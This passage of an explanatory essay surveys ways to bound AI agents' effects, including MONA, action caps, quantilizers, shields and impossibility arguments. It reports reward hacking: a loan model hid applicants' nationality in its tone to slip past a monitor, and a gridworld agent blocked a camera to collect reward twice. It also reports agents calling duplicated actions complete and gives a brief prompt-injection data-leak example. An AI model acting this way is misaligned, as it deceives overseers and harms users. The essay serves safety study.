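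In the loan environment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by hiding clues to the nationality in the text. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on the test applications greatly reduced this model's score but did not affect the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

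A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing in either case. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, because in one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third environment was a gridworld where the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view with one block and collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA did not learn to do this, while agents with longer training horizons did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with considerable noise there was still a horizon at which it performed well without obstructing the camera.

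These results support MONA in environments designed to contain a particular hack. They don't show how often such hacks would occur in ordinary use, or how MONA performs over long tasks with language models. A fourth environment, an auction with two competing agents, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion there either.

### What MONA leaves open

In the most informative experiment, the researchers gave the rewritten loan application to a fixed copy of the model and used that copy's decision as the approval, instead of judging the application directly. The agent quickly learned to hide the nationality again, although its training was still myopic. The approval now carried information about outcomes, so it rewarded the hack for its effect on the decision.

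Suppose the grocer adds approval to the day's profit. She could make the same mistake by waiting until the end of the quarter and approving each price according to the profit it brought in. The price of $2.50 would then get the highest approval, and the agent would learn to drive out the rival, just as an agent with a 90-day horizon would. But if she subtracts $20 from the value of charging $3.00 because she thinks closing the rival would be bad for the town, that value falls to $100 and the agent charges $4.00. Here MONA prevents a distant effect that plain myopia would have caused.

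Less direct links between approval and outcomes are harder to judge. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by expected safety. They rank an overseer's own predictions safest and full knowledge of what happened least safe, since it turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls between the two. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect the agent to score well and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the concealment without knowing about it.

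MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. And removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An action approved for other reasons may happen to set up a later hack, and a model may hack without being rewarded for it because of aims it acquired elsewhere in its training.

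A longer horizon does not even reliably lead to more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem where a one-step agent happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while a two-step agent takes one worth −91. They use it to explain why they can't prove that a given horizon excludes a given class of hacks, though they think an agent is much less likely to find a hack by chance than by planning for it.

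### What a myopic agent's choices reveal

If nobody can guarantee that a myopic agent's effects will stay small, an overseer might at least hope to forecast them by studying how the agent behaves. For agents with long-term goals, a theorem supports this hope. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that follow instructions made up of a sequence of goals. Suppose an agent can handle sequences of up to n goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. By watching which options it chooses, an observer can then estimate the probability P of any one-step change in its environment, with an error of at most

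√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 50, δ = 0.1 and a change with a probability of one half, the error is at most about 0.11. The agent's policy therefore contains a usable model of its world, whatever its internal design. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules don't change, that the agent observes it fully, and that every state is reachable from every other.

At n = 1 the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem to show that this isn't just a weakness of the formula. They define an optimal myopic agent as one that always chooses the action most likely to bring about a desired state on the next step. Nobody can use such an agent's policy to narrow down any transition probability to a range smaller than 0 to 1.

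Suppose, for example, that the peach agent's only goal is to sell out today, and $3.00 gives it the best chance. It will charge $3.00 whether that chance is 90% or 10%, as long as every other price gives it a lower one. So the agent doesn't need to know the probability, and we can't infer it from the price.

The theorem is about the information in a policy and doesn't limit the policy's effects on the world. The agent in the table charged $3.00 every day and forced a rival to close without any information about the rival's savings. The theorem even makes myopia look somewhat worse as a way to bound consequences, because an overseer can't recover a forecast from the agent's choices and has to get one elsewhere. But it doesn't imply that every myopic agent is ignorant, since a language model trained with MONA may have learned a great deal about the world beforehand.

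### Whether the foresight has only moved

MONA still requires someone to foresee the consequences, and it gives that job to the overseer. This is an obvious objection to the method, but Farquhar and colleagues accept it and regard it as the method's purpose. Ordinary training can reinforce a plan that no human understands, whereas MONA reinforces an early step only if the overseer expects it to help. They also argue that judging a plan is easier than inventing it, so the overseer can approve steps she would not have thought of.

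This answer is convincing for deliberate plans, where the danger comes from the agent's search for reward, but much weaker for feedback that nobody intends. An overseer for the second fly-book seller would have seen a program add a sensible 27% margin each day, and would probably have approved it every time, because another seller set the other multiplier. An agent trained on long-term outcomes might have learned that the book never sold at such a high price. For effects like these, MONA works only as well as the overseer can predict how other people and systems will respond, and the agent's experience of later consequences can't correct those predictions during training.

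The restriction also makes the agent less useful. If the overseer had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible policy, and if approval were based on how well an expert could be expected to do after each action, it would do at least as well as copying the expert. But it would struggle to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo made in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and correct. They recommended it for more capable systems and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

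For those systems, the overseer also has to choose how much the agent may do before the next judgment. A step could be one reply in a conversation or a week's work, and MONA gives no protection against what happens within it. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm. They add that nobody yet knows how small that is for strongly superhuman systems.

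## Does limiting what an agent may do limit what follows?

A designer who can't measure an agent's impact can still restrict what it does, for example by limiting how long it runs, how much it spends or which tools it can use. These limits are easy to state and check because they refer to the agent's behaviour, not the state of the world. They directly bound the agent's first effect on the world, but they bound later effects only if those effects depend on further action by the agent.

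### Tasks that an agent can finish

A *task-limited agent* has a goal that it can complete with bounded effort, after which it has nothing left to do. "Sell this crate of peaches by Saturday" is such a goal, but "Make as much profit as you can" is not, because there is always more profit to make.

Some goals look finite but are not. Arbital uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep pouring water into a full cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. An agent that maximises the probability that the cauldron is full never finishes, because one more bucket might raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The designer can instead let the agent stop at 99%. Choosing an option that is good enough is called *satisficing*.

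A threshold gives the agent a reason to stop, but it doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions the obvious objection that a satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximises, because that can be a very effective way to reach a target.

The effects can also continue after the task ends. Arbital describes an agent that paints every car pink using paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. The agent stops when the last car is pink, but the machines keep copying themselves. A rule against all further consequences would be too strict, because people should be able to notice that their cars are pink. One option it discusses is to allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. People would notice almost any pink paint, but very few kinds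 copy themselves. However, an agent shutting down a nuclear power plant should try especially hard to prevent a radiation leak, not aim for the typical consequences of a shutdown.

### Capping the number of actions

Osogami's 2025 proposal would limit how many steps an agent takes without a human. Osogami argues that impact measures are impractical for the worst risks because they depend on the state of the world. Nobody knows which features of the world would warn of an irreversible catastrophe, so nobody can choose a few to monitor, and observing everything is impossible. Actions are easier to track because developers decide which ones are available and the agent can record each one it takes.

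The cap would rise one action at a time, as people learn from experience that shorter sequences carry very low risk from any ordinary starting state. An agent that needs more actions has to consult a human and continue under careful supervision. Osogami compares this to how regulators might accept models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations because models trained with 10²⁴ have caused no serious trouble.

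Developers would give a regulator the list of permitted actions, the proposed cap and the evidence for it. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as messages to people, and ignore the agent's internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the cap would apply to all their actions combined. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

Collecting the evidence would be difficult. An agent with ten possible actions at each step can follow a billion different sequences of nine steps. Testing a sample is more realistic, but after 3,000 harmless runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is still about one in a thousand. Each run also has to last long enough for delayed harm to appear.

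A more basic objection is that one short action can start a long process. The peach agent takes 365 actions to set a new price every day for a year, but if it can run code, it can write a program that sets all those prices and start it with a single action. Osogami partly anticipates this, saying that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its range of actions is too open-ended for developers to ensure that each one is safe. That condition might exclude most agents that can run arbitrary code. Osogami also accepts that the length of a sequence of actions is not a direct measure of risk, and claims only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length.

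A cap is more useful when the harm depends on the agent continuing to act. In the earlier price war, the rival ran out of money after 30 days. Reviewing the agent every 14 days would give the owner two chances to prevent the rival's closure, but only if she knows how the rival is doing.

### Tools, permissions, money and time

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building AI systems from several agents, each with deliberately limited abilities, permissions and resources. For example, an office assistant that can see private data and read untrusted web pages should not also be able to send messages freely. If it could, an outsider could put instructions on a web page that lead it to send out the data. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack.

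This is a position paper, so it supports the proposal with arguments and analogies instead of tests. The table applies some common limits to the peach agent.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prices from $2 to $6 | the price on the shop's own sign | rivals' prices, and whether they stay open |
| Permission to edit one price | the records the agent can change | how people respond to the price |
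| Spending of $500 a week | the money the agent pays out | losses from selling too cheaply |
| Ten days of running time | the agent's own later choices | responses already under way |

The time limit prevents the agent from reacting to its own earlier effects, but other people and systems can keep the loop going. Suppose the agent raises its price by one cent a day for ten days and then stops. If the other shops' responses have a loop gain of 0.9, prices are about 6.5 cents too high on the tenth day and less than a cent too high 18 days later. If the gain is 1.05, prices are 12.6 cents too high on the tenth day, and the shops' responses to one another could raise the excess to more than $16 over the next hundred days.

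A limit bounds later effects if every round of the loop has to pass through the step it limits. A price ceiling in either seller's program would therefore have stopped the fly book's price from climbing.

Hyland and colleagues argue that a system of limited agents can still be useful because a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. But those things can include harm, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hyland and colleagues therefore want permissions and audit trails for the connections between agents too. They would also restrict any agent that coordinates the others, because an unrestricted coordinator would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid.

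These measures require someone with authority over all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority. In each successive situation, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself. The peach agent is closest to the third, because its owner can restrict her own program as tightly as she likes but cannot restrict her rivals'.

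### Agent loops without an effective stop

A limit can also fail because it doesn't cover the loop that needs it. An agent built on a language model typically calls the model, carries out the action the model chose, adds the result to its record and calls the model again. Most software for building agents lets developers cap the number of rounds, but developers sometimes leave the cap out, set it wrongly or put it around the wrong part of the program.

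In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that finds such mistakes by analyzing an agent's source code without running it. The tool traces the paths by which one round can trigger another and checks whether an effective limit covers each path. It scanned 6,549 projects and reported 74 problems. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

These numbers show that the tool's warnings are usually right, but not how many faulty loops it missed, so they can't establish how common the problem is. They also count flaws in code rather than agents that ran out of control.

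In bisheng, one of the projects, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. After each web search call, the program adds the exchange to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The code includes a command to exit a loop, but it exits only a smaller loop inside the main one. The agent therefore stops only if the model happens to reply without a tool call.

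Even if every loop has a cap, an agent can still make many attempts, because the caps on nested loops multiply. Suppose an agent has 25 turns, each turn can start a helper with 25 turns of its own, and the helper can try each action up to three times. One request can then lead to 1,875 attempts. Hou and colleagues warn that runaway loops can repeat effects on the outside world as well as run up costs.

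### Repeating an action whose outcome is unknown

An agent may also repeat an action because it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. If the connection times out while it is charging a customer, for example, the agent can't tell whether the request was lost, the charge went through but the reply never arrived, or the service is still processing the charge.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li deliberately caused faults and recorded every action that took effect. The table shows how often a duplicate occurred with the six strongest models.

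| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agents usually checked whether the action had taken effect and found that it had. If the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, so they often sent it again and both requests took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again still produced a duplicate. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success, so it had no reason to check.

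Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always completes the job within ten minutes if the original request was lost, which means it must send a second request within that time. If the original is instead delayed for more than ten minutes, the agent sees the same things, so it still sends the second request and the customer pays twice.

Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds and a program made agents wait two minutes before checking, they took the right number of actions in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84% of episodes, and episodes lasted 50 minutes on average.

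A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies the action the agent intends. If two requests have the same key, the service carries out the action only once. When Li changed the services so that every such request could include a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key on the second try.

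*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. Including the time period could cause the failure Li observed if the second try falls in a new period and gets a new key. The paper also says that checking without keys leaves only "a small window" for duplicates. In Li's tests with delayed requests, duplicates occurred in that window in more than half of the episodes.

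Li caused the faults on purpose, so the rates don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. No duplicates occurred in episodes without a fault. When duplicates occurred, the agents reported the task as complete 90% of the time, so an owner can't rely on the agents' reports to find them.

A key ensures that one intended action has at most one first effect, but it doesn't limit what follows from that effect. Keys wouldn't have stopped the fly book's price from rising, because each new price was a new action. An action can also be worded so that it is safe to repeat, such as "set the price to $3.10" instead of "raise the price by ten cents."

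### Actions that someone can undo

Another approach is to let an agent act freely only when someone could reverse the result. *Small agents should know what their tools do* labels tools by whether they only calculate something, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or do something irreversible. The labels depend on consequences, so sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. The agent has to propose an irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm before taking it.

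The researchers trained small language models on examples of this behaviour. The models learned it for the tools they had practised with, but it transferred only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. Without the labels in the tool descriptions, a model tended to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names.

A fixed label can also become wrong when circumstances change. The grocer can restore yesterday's peach price in seconds, so changing the price counts as correctable. But if the rival is down to its last $100, one more day at the lower price could close it permanently.

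Even when an effect stays reversible, harm accumulates until somebody notices it. A one-cent effect that grows by 10% a day reaches 2.6 cents after ten days and $1.17 after fifty. Reversibility therefore bounds the harm only if the owner also limits how long a problem can go unnoticed.

### Choosing at random from trusted plans

Taylor's *quantilizer*, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, gives a guarantee that does include later effects. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over possible actions, for example how likely a person is to choose each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution and chooses from it at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. At q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes more like an agent that always takes the best-ranked action.

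Suppose action a has probability p(a) in the trusted distribution and cost c(a), which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can raise the probability of any action to at most p(a)/q. The expected cost is therefore at most

(1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a),

or 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the factor is 10.

For example, suppose the grocer has 1,000 pricing plans for the season and would be equally likely to follow any of them. One would close a rival shop and cost the town $50,000, but nobody knows which. A random choice from all the plans has an expected cost of $50. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so even if the harmful plan is among them, the expected cost is $500. If the harmful plan is also the most profitable, an agent that maximises profit will choose it and cost the town the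 full $50,000.

The cost c(a) can include everything that follows from a plan, over any period and through any number of feedback loops. Nobody has to predict or describe these effects in advance. The guarantee also applies to the kind of bound defined in the opening section. Let the cost be 1 if the difference from the baseline, D, exceeds B at any time up to day H, and 0 otherwise. If D exceeds B in that period with probability δ under the trusted distribution, it does so with probability at most δ/q under the quantilizer. For q = 0.1, a risk of 0.1% becomes at most 1%.

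The guarantee fails if benefits can offset harms. Suppose half of the trusted plans do $100 of unnoticed harm and the other half do $100 of unnoticed good. The average cost is zero, so the guaranteed limit of ten times the average is also zero, but the quantilizer might choose only harmful plans. The cost must therefore include harms without subtracting benefits.

MIRI reports that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this guarantee on harm. A strategy that gave any action more than 1/q times its trusted probability would break the guarantee if that action caused all the harm. Within this limit, the agent gets the most utility by putting as much probability as possible on the highest-ranked actions. The limit also makes the agent unlikely to build a maximiser, provided the trusted distribution gives that action a very low probability.

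### One choice or ten

The factor of 10 applies when the agent chooses a whole plan at once. If it makes ten separate choices, each with q = 0.1, the factors multiply and the expected cost can be up to 10¹⁰ times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose the grocer charges $2.50 on one day in ten, chosen at random. A rival would close after ten days in a row at that price, but recovers whenever the price goes back up. The chance that the grocer would charge $2.50 on ten particular days in a row is one in ten billion. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes a new choice each day and ranks $2.50 highest every time, it charges that price on all ten days and the rival closes, even though the grocer might have charged $2.50 on any one of those days.

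According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. To keep the total factor at 10 over n choices, the designer can set q for each choice to the larger value 0.1^(1/n). With ten choices, the agent would choose from the best 79% of the distribution each time. With a year of daily choices, it would choose from the best 99.4% and do little more than imitate the grocer. Choosing a whole year's plan at once keeps the factor at 10 with q = 0.1, but requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, including how each plan responds to events.

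The factors also multiply across agents. If ten shops each use a separate quantilizer with q = 0.1, their expected joint cost can be up to 10¹⁰ times what it would be if all ten followed the trusted distribution.

### Trusted at what scale and speed?

Allowing ten times the harm of the trusted distribution is acceptable only if that distribution causes very little harm in the conditions where the agent works. The grocer's past prices may be safe for one shop that changes its price once a day. If a thousand shops used the same distribution and responded to the same weather forecast, they might all hold a half-price sale on the same day, which could ruin growers even though a sale at one shop would be harmless.

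Speed can have a similar effect. With a loop gain of 1.05 per price change, an effect grows about fourfold in a month of daily changes. With hourly changes, it would grow more than a quadrillionfold in the same month if nothing else stopped the growth. The distribution of prices could be identical in both cases, but the consequences of following it would be very different.

A model might learn the distribution from the grocer's records. If it predicts her very accurately, it may give almost all the probability to the one price she would have chosen, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. A less accurate model may give some probability to prices she would never set. If those prices have 2% of the probability and look profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose them 20% of the time.

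The grocer could estimate the cost of the trusted distribution by following it in her own shop for a season. This would give her some evidence about one shop that sets prices daily, but she would need new evidence before using the distribution in a chain or changing prices hourly, even if q stayed the same.

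## Can a bound be proved, or proved impossible?

A proof can cover every case its assumptions allow, including cases no trial has tested. Control engineers prove limits on how machines behave, and some researchers want similar proofs for AI. Others argue that no proof could cover a sufficiently capable AI, or even that such an AI is certain to eventually make the Earth unlivable.

### Proofs about one small system

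Let x be the gap, in cents, between the town's average peach price and its baseline, with negative values when the price is below the baseline. The other shops' responses multiply the gap by 1.2 each day. The peach agent can push the average up or down by as much as 3 cents a day, written u, and outside events such as a late delivery can shift it by as much as 1 cent, written w. Then

x(t+1) = 1.2 · x(t) + u + w.

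Suppose the town wants the gap never to exceed 12 cents in either direction.

*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states the system could be in on each day. It carries a whole range of states forward at once instead of simulating each possible history separately. The table shows the largest possible gap when the starting gap is 1 cent or less. In the last column, the agent pushes against the full gap it sees each morning, so the next day's gap is 0.2 · x + w.

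| Day | Agent does nothing | Agent pushes against the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 1.25 |

With an idle agent, the proof of the 12-cent limit covers only five days. In the opening section's terms, this is a bound with H = 5 and δ = 0.

The last column suggests a limit that holds forever, but a table covers only finitely many days, so it can't prove one. One way to prove it is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If today's gap is at most 1.25 cents and the agent pushes against it, tomorrow's gap is at most 0.2 × 1.25 + 1, which is 1.25 again. The same step applies on every later day, so the bound continues to hold.

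The agent can also keep the gap within a much larger set. At 10 cents, the largest correction and the worst luck give 12 − 3 + 1, or 10, so the agent can always hold the gap at 10 or below if it starts there. From 11 cents, the gap could reach 11.2, 11.4, 11.7 and then 12.1, even with the largest correction every day. A gap of 11 cents is still within the town's limit, but the agent may already be unable to prevent a violation.

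A *barrier function* turns the edge of such a set into a rule for choosing actions. Let B(x) = 10 − |x|, the distance left before the edge, and require the agent to choose so that, whatever w turns out to be,

B(tomorrow) ≥ ½ · B(today).

Halving a positive number never makes it negative, so the gap never passes 10 cents. When the gap is 4 cents, the rule lets the agent raise the average by up to 1.2 cents. When it is 8 cents, the agent has to lower the average by at least 1.6 cents, so it starts correcting well before the gap reaches the limit.

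Barrier functions can also bound risk in random systems. Suppose some function V of the state is never negative, its expected value never rises from one day to the next, and it is at least 1 wherever the limit is broken. Then the probability of ever breaking the limit is at most the starting value of V. If V starts at 0.01, the risk is at most 1% over all future days, whereas a sum of daily risks grows with the number of days.

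*Shielding* applies these results while an agent runs. A small program, the shield, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could take the system out of the invariant set. When the gap is 5 cents or less, no permitted push can take it past 10 in one day, so the shield never interferes. At 9 cents, the shield requires a cut of at least 1.8. The proof depends only on the actions that get through, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands.

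A shield that checked only tomorrow's gap against the 12-cent limit would fail. With the gap at 9 cents, the shield would allow a rise of 0.2, which could take the gap to exactly 12 cents. The day after, even the largest possible correction might leave the gap at 12.4 cents.

### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees depend on the world model, here the gain of 1.2 and the limits on u and w. If another shop opens and the gain becomes 1.3, the old proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the town. The largest gap the agent can hold is then about 6.7 cents. From 8 cents, which the old proof treats as safe, the gap could pass 12 on the sixth day even if the agent makes the largest correction every time.

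A designer can allow for some of this error by proving the limit for a range of models. If the gain could be anything up to 1.25, the agent can hold any gap up to 8 cents, so the shield should use 8 instead of 10. This restricts the agent more and protects only against gains within the range. The proof also covers only what the model contains. The equation doesn't include rival shops closing, so a town that cares about closures needs a larger model.

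*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems around guarantees of this form. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. That year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

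*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives a small-scale example of a complete guarantee. It starts from Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for a child. In the paper's simulated world, a few people become thirsty and ask an agent for water, which it must bring within two steps. The agent also has its own task, which earns reward, and the water is sometimes poisoned.

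Each action gets a score for acceptability,

g = 1 − C,

where C is the smallest level of harm that the agent can be sure not to exceed if it takes this action and then chooses as well as possible. A gate at the point of action blocks anything that scores below ½, as long as some action scores at least that much. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Doing its own task for one step harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and deliver it. That action therefore scores 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1.

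The gate is a veto, so a blocked action stays blocked however much reward it would bring. Multiplying the agent's own value by g would be weaker, because an action with a value of 100 and g = 0.2 would count as 20 and beat a harmless action worth 10. A fixed penalty has a similar weakness unless the value of the agent's own goals is capped.

Balogh also considers an agent that keeps learning, because further learning could erode the scores. An update is accepted only if the changed network can still recover every certified judgement by a set margin. Balogh proves that any number of accepted updates preserves those judgements. In the experiments, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and made the same decisions as a shield that looks ahead. A version that considered only immediate harm let some people go without water when it could have helped them.

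This covers one route of recursive feedback, an agent's changes to itself, and only under strict conditions. The agent must have a correct model of what follows each action, the definition of harm must be fixed in advance, and nothing may tamper with the gate or the update rule. The modelled world reduces to 27 kinds of situation. Balogh offers no guarantee for worlds outside the declared family, and gives examples where leaving out one relevant distinction makes the scores unreliable. A real town would need far more kinds of situation, and someone would have to establish that the list was complete.

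### What no single procedure can decide

*Rice's theorem*, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, is a different obstacle. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no single procedure can always tell correctly whether a given program has it.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone claimed to have a checker that could tell whether any program would ever set a price above $6. Take any program P, sealed off so that it can't set prices itself, and write a new program that does two things:

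1. run P on some input;
2. if P stops, set the price of peaches to $7.

The new program breaks the price limit if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore decide whether any given P stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to advanced AI. They consider a procedure that would predict whether an AI will harm people and, if so, stop it. They assume that a superintelligent AI could run any program a computer can run, so the procedure would have to handle all of them. By replacing the second step above with "harm people", they show that no procedure can predict harm perfectly, just as none can predict whether every program stops. Giving the procedure a full description of the world would not help.

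The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. The owner can let a checker answer "don't know" and refuse to run any program that gets this answer. The owner would reject many harmless programs, but no program that passed would break the limit. It is also easy to write programs whose safety is obvious. If the last line of a pricing program lowers any price above $6 to $6 before sending it to the sign, the sign never shows more than $6, whatever the rest of the program computes.

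Time limits also help, because whether a program breaks a rule within its first million steps is decidable. Someone can run it that long and check. But there may be too many possible inputs to check each one. A pricing program that sees one of ten situations each day could face 10³⁶⁵ different sequences in a year. Reachability analysis avoids listing them by tracking whole ranges of possibilities together, but it works only for systems whose structure allows this.

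A shield avoids the theorem for the limits it enforces, because nobody has to predict what the program behind it will propose. If the program runs forever without proposing anything, the shield can apply a default action when time runs out. But the shield must cover every way the agent can act. If the agent can start another program outside the shield, it is again an arbitrary program and the theorem applies.

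The undecidability results rule out a universal safety checker, which is a good reason not to give an agent unrestricted code and hope to inspect it afterwards. They don't imply that every powerful AI is uncontrollable. The peach agent's program could be simple enough to check line by line, but the owner would still need a correct model of the other shops, which is the hard part.

### How many responses a controller needs

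The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby offered a limit on control that applies to any regulator, whether or not it is a computer. His *law of requisite variety* compares the number of different disturbances with the number of different responses available. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, state it with V, the logarithm of the number of states that can be told apart. Complete control of an environment E by a regulator R requires V(R) ≥ V(E), and the variety left in the result is at least

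V(E) − V(R).

Suppose the grocer's market can be in any of 64 situations each morning, and her agent can choose among four prices. If no two situations lead to the same outcome at the same price, the agent can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 64/4, or 16. Measured in bits, this is 6 − 2 = 4. To get the same outcome every day, the agent would need 64 different prices.

The agent also has to know which situation it is in. Wang and colleagues give a matching limit for information. The uncertainty left in the result is at least the uncertainty of the disturbances minus the capacity of the channel through which corrections pass. If the agent learns only one bit each morning, such as whether rain is forecast, at least five of the six bits of uncertainty remain, however many prices it can choose.

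The law requires a controller to be as complex as the world only if the controller must remove every difference in the world. If all 16 remaining outcomes are acceptable to the town, four prices are enough. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees in many kinds of weather. Two responses are enough because the thermostat doesn't regulate the temperature within that range, and because the walls absorb many disturbances before it has to respond.

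*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements for control: being able to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough agreement between the goals of a system's parts; and requisite variety, which includes how often and how quickly a system can intervene as well as how many actions it has.

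Under this definition, control comes in degrees and belongs to a particular person or group. The grocer may fully control her own price while the town loses control of fruit prices. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control this way without any AI gaining it, and that systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause the loss.

Ashby's law matters most for a bound when people list many outcomes to protect or when the outcomes have to stay within narrow ranges. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent normally work with a compressed description of its surroundings, limited to what the task requires, and use a fuller one only when that fails. This requires a way to detect the failure.

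### An argument that control must eventually fail

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen make the strongest claim of impossibility. Ellen credits Landry with the technical reasoning in *The Control Problem*. Their claim applies to what Ellen calls self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning AI that learns from its surroundings and no longer needs people to operate, repair or manufacture its parts. The peach agent is not such a system because it depends on the grocer for electricity and on chip factories that people run.

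This limit is also much looser than most in earlier sections. In *Limits to Control*, a 2025 description of the research field, Remmelt Ellen counts an AI as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive over the long term, which means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. The argument can be put in five steps.

1. To keep its effects within limits, the system has to detect, model and correct them, and the components that do this work have effects of their own.
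2. Correction comes after the effect, so some effects spread before the system responds.
3. Feedback can amplify the effects that it missed.
4. Among these effects, the ones that help components persist or multiply become more common over time.
5. Artificial components need conditions that living things can't survive, so the accumulated effects eventually kill everyone.

### Can a system keep track of itself?

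Ellen argues that as a system grows, it can control a smaller share of its own effects. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs that might interact, and two hundred form 19,900. Adding components to monitor the others therefore adds possible interactions faster than it adds monitors. Ellen also claims that the possible interactions grow exponentially, because groups of three or more components can interact too.

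Monitoring the monitors need not lead to an endless regress. Suppose each component needs one fifth of a monitor, and monitors need watching at the same rate. Then 100 components need 25 monitors, for a total of 100/(1 − 0.2) = 125. The total becomes infinite only if each component needs at least one whole monitor. Ellen's argument implies that this fraction rises with the system's size, while engineers try to keep it down by dividing a system into modules with few connections. Neither the essay nor its replies estimate the fraction for any real design.

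Also, a system may not need to track most of its effects individually. The shield in the peach example monitors a single number, and w accounts for everything else that happens in the town. The proof holds as long as w stays within 1 cent, even if nobody knows what causes it. In a related proposal, one reader of Ellen's essay suggested stating an AI's goal in terms of *natural abstractions*, general concepts that remain useful as a model of the world improves, much as arithmetic does.

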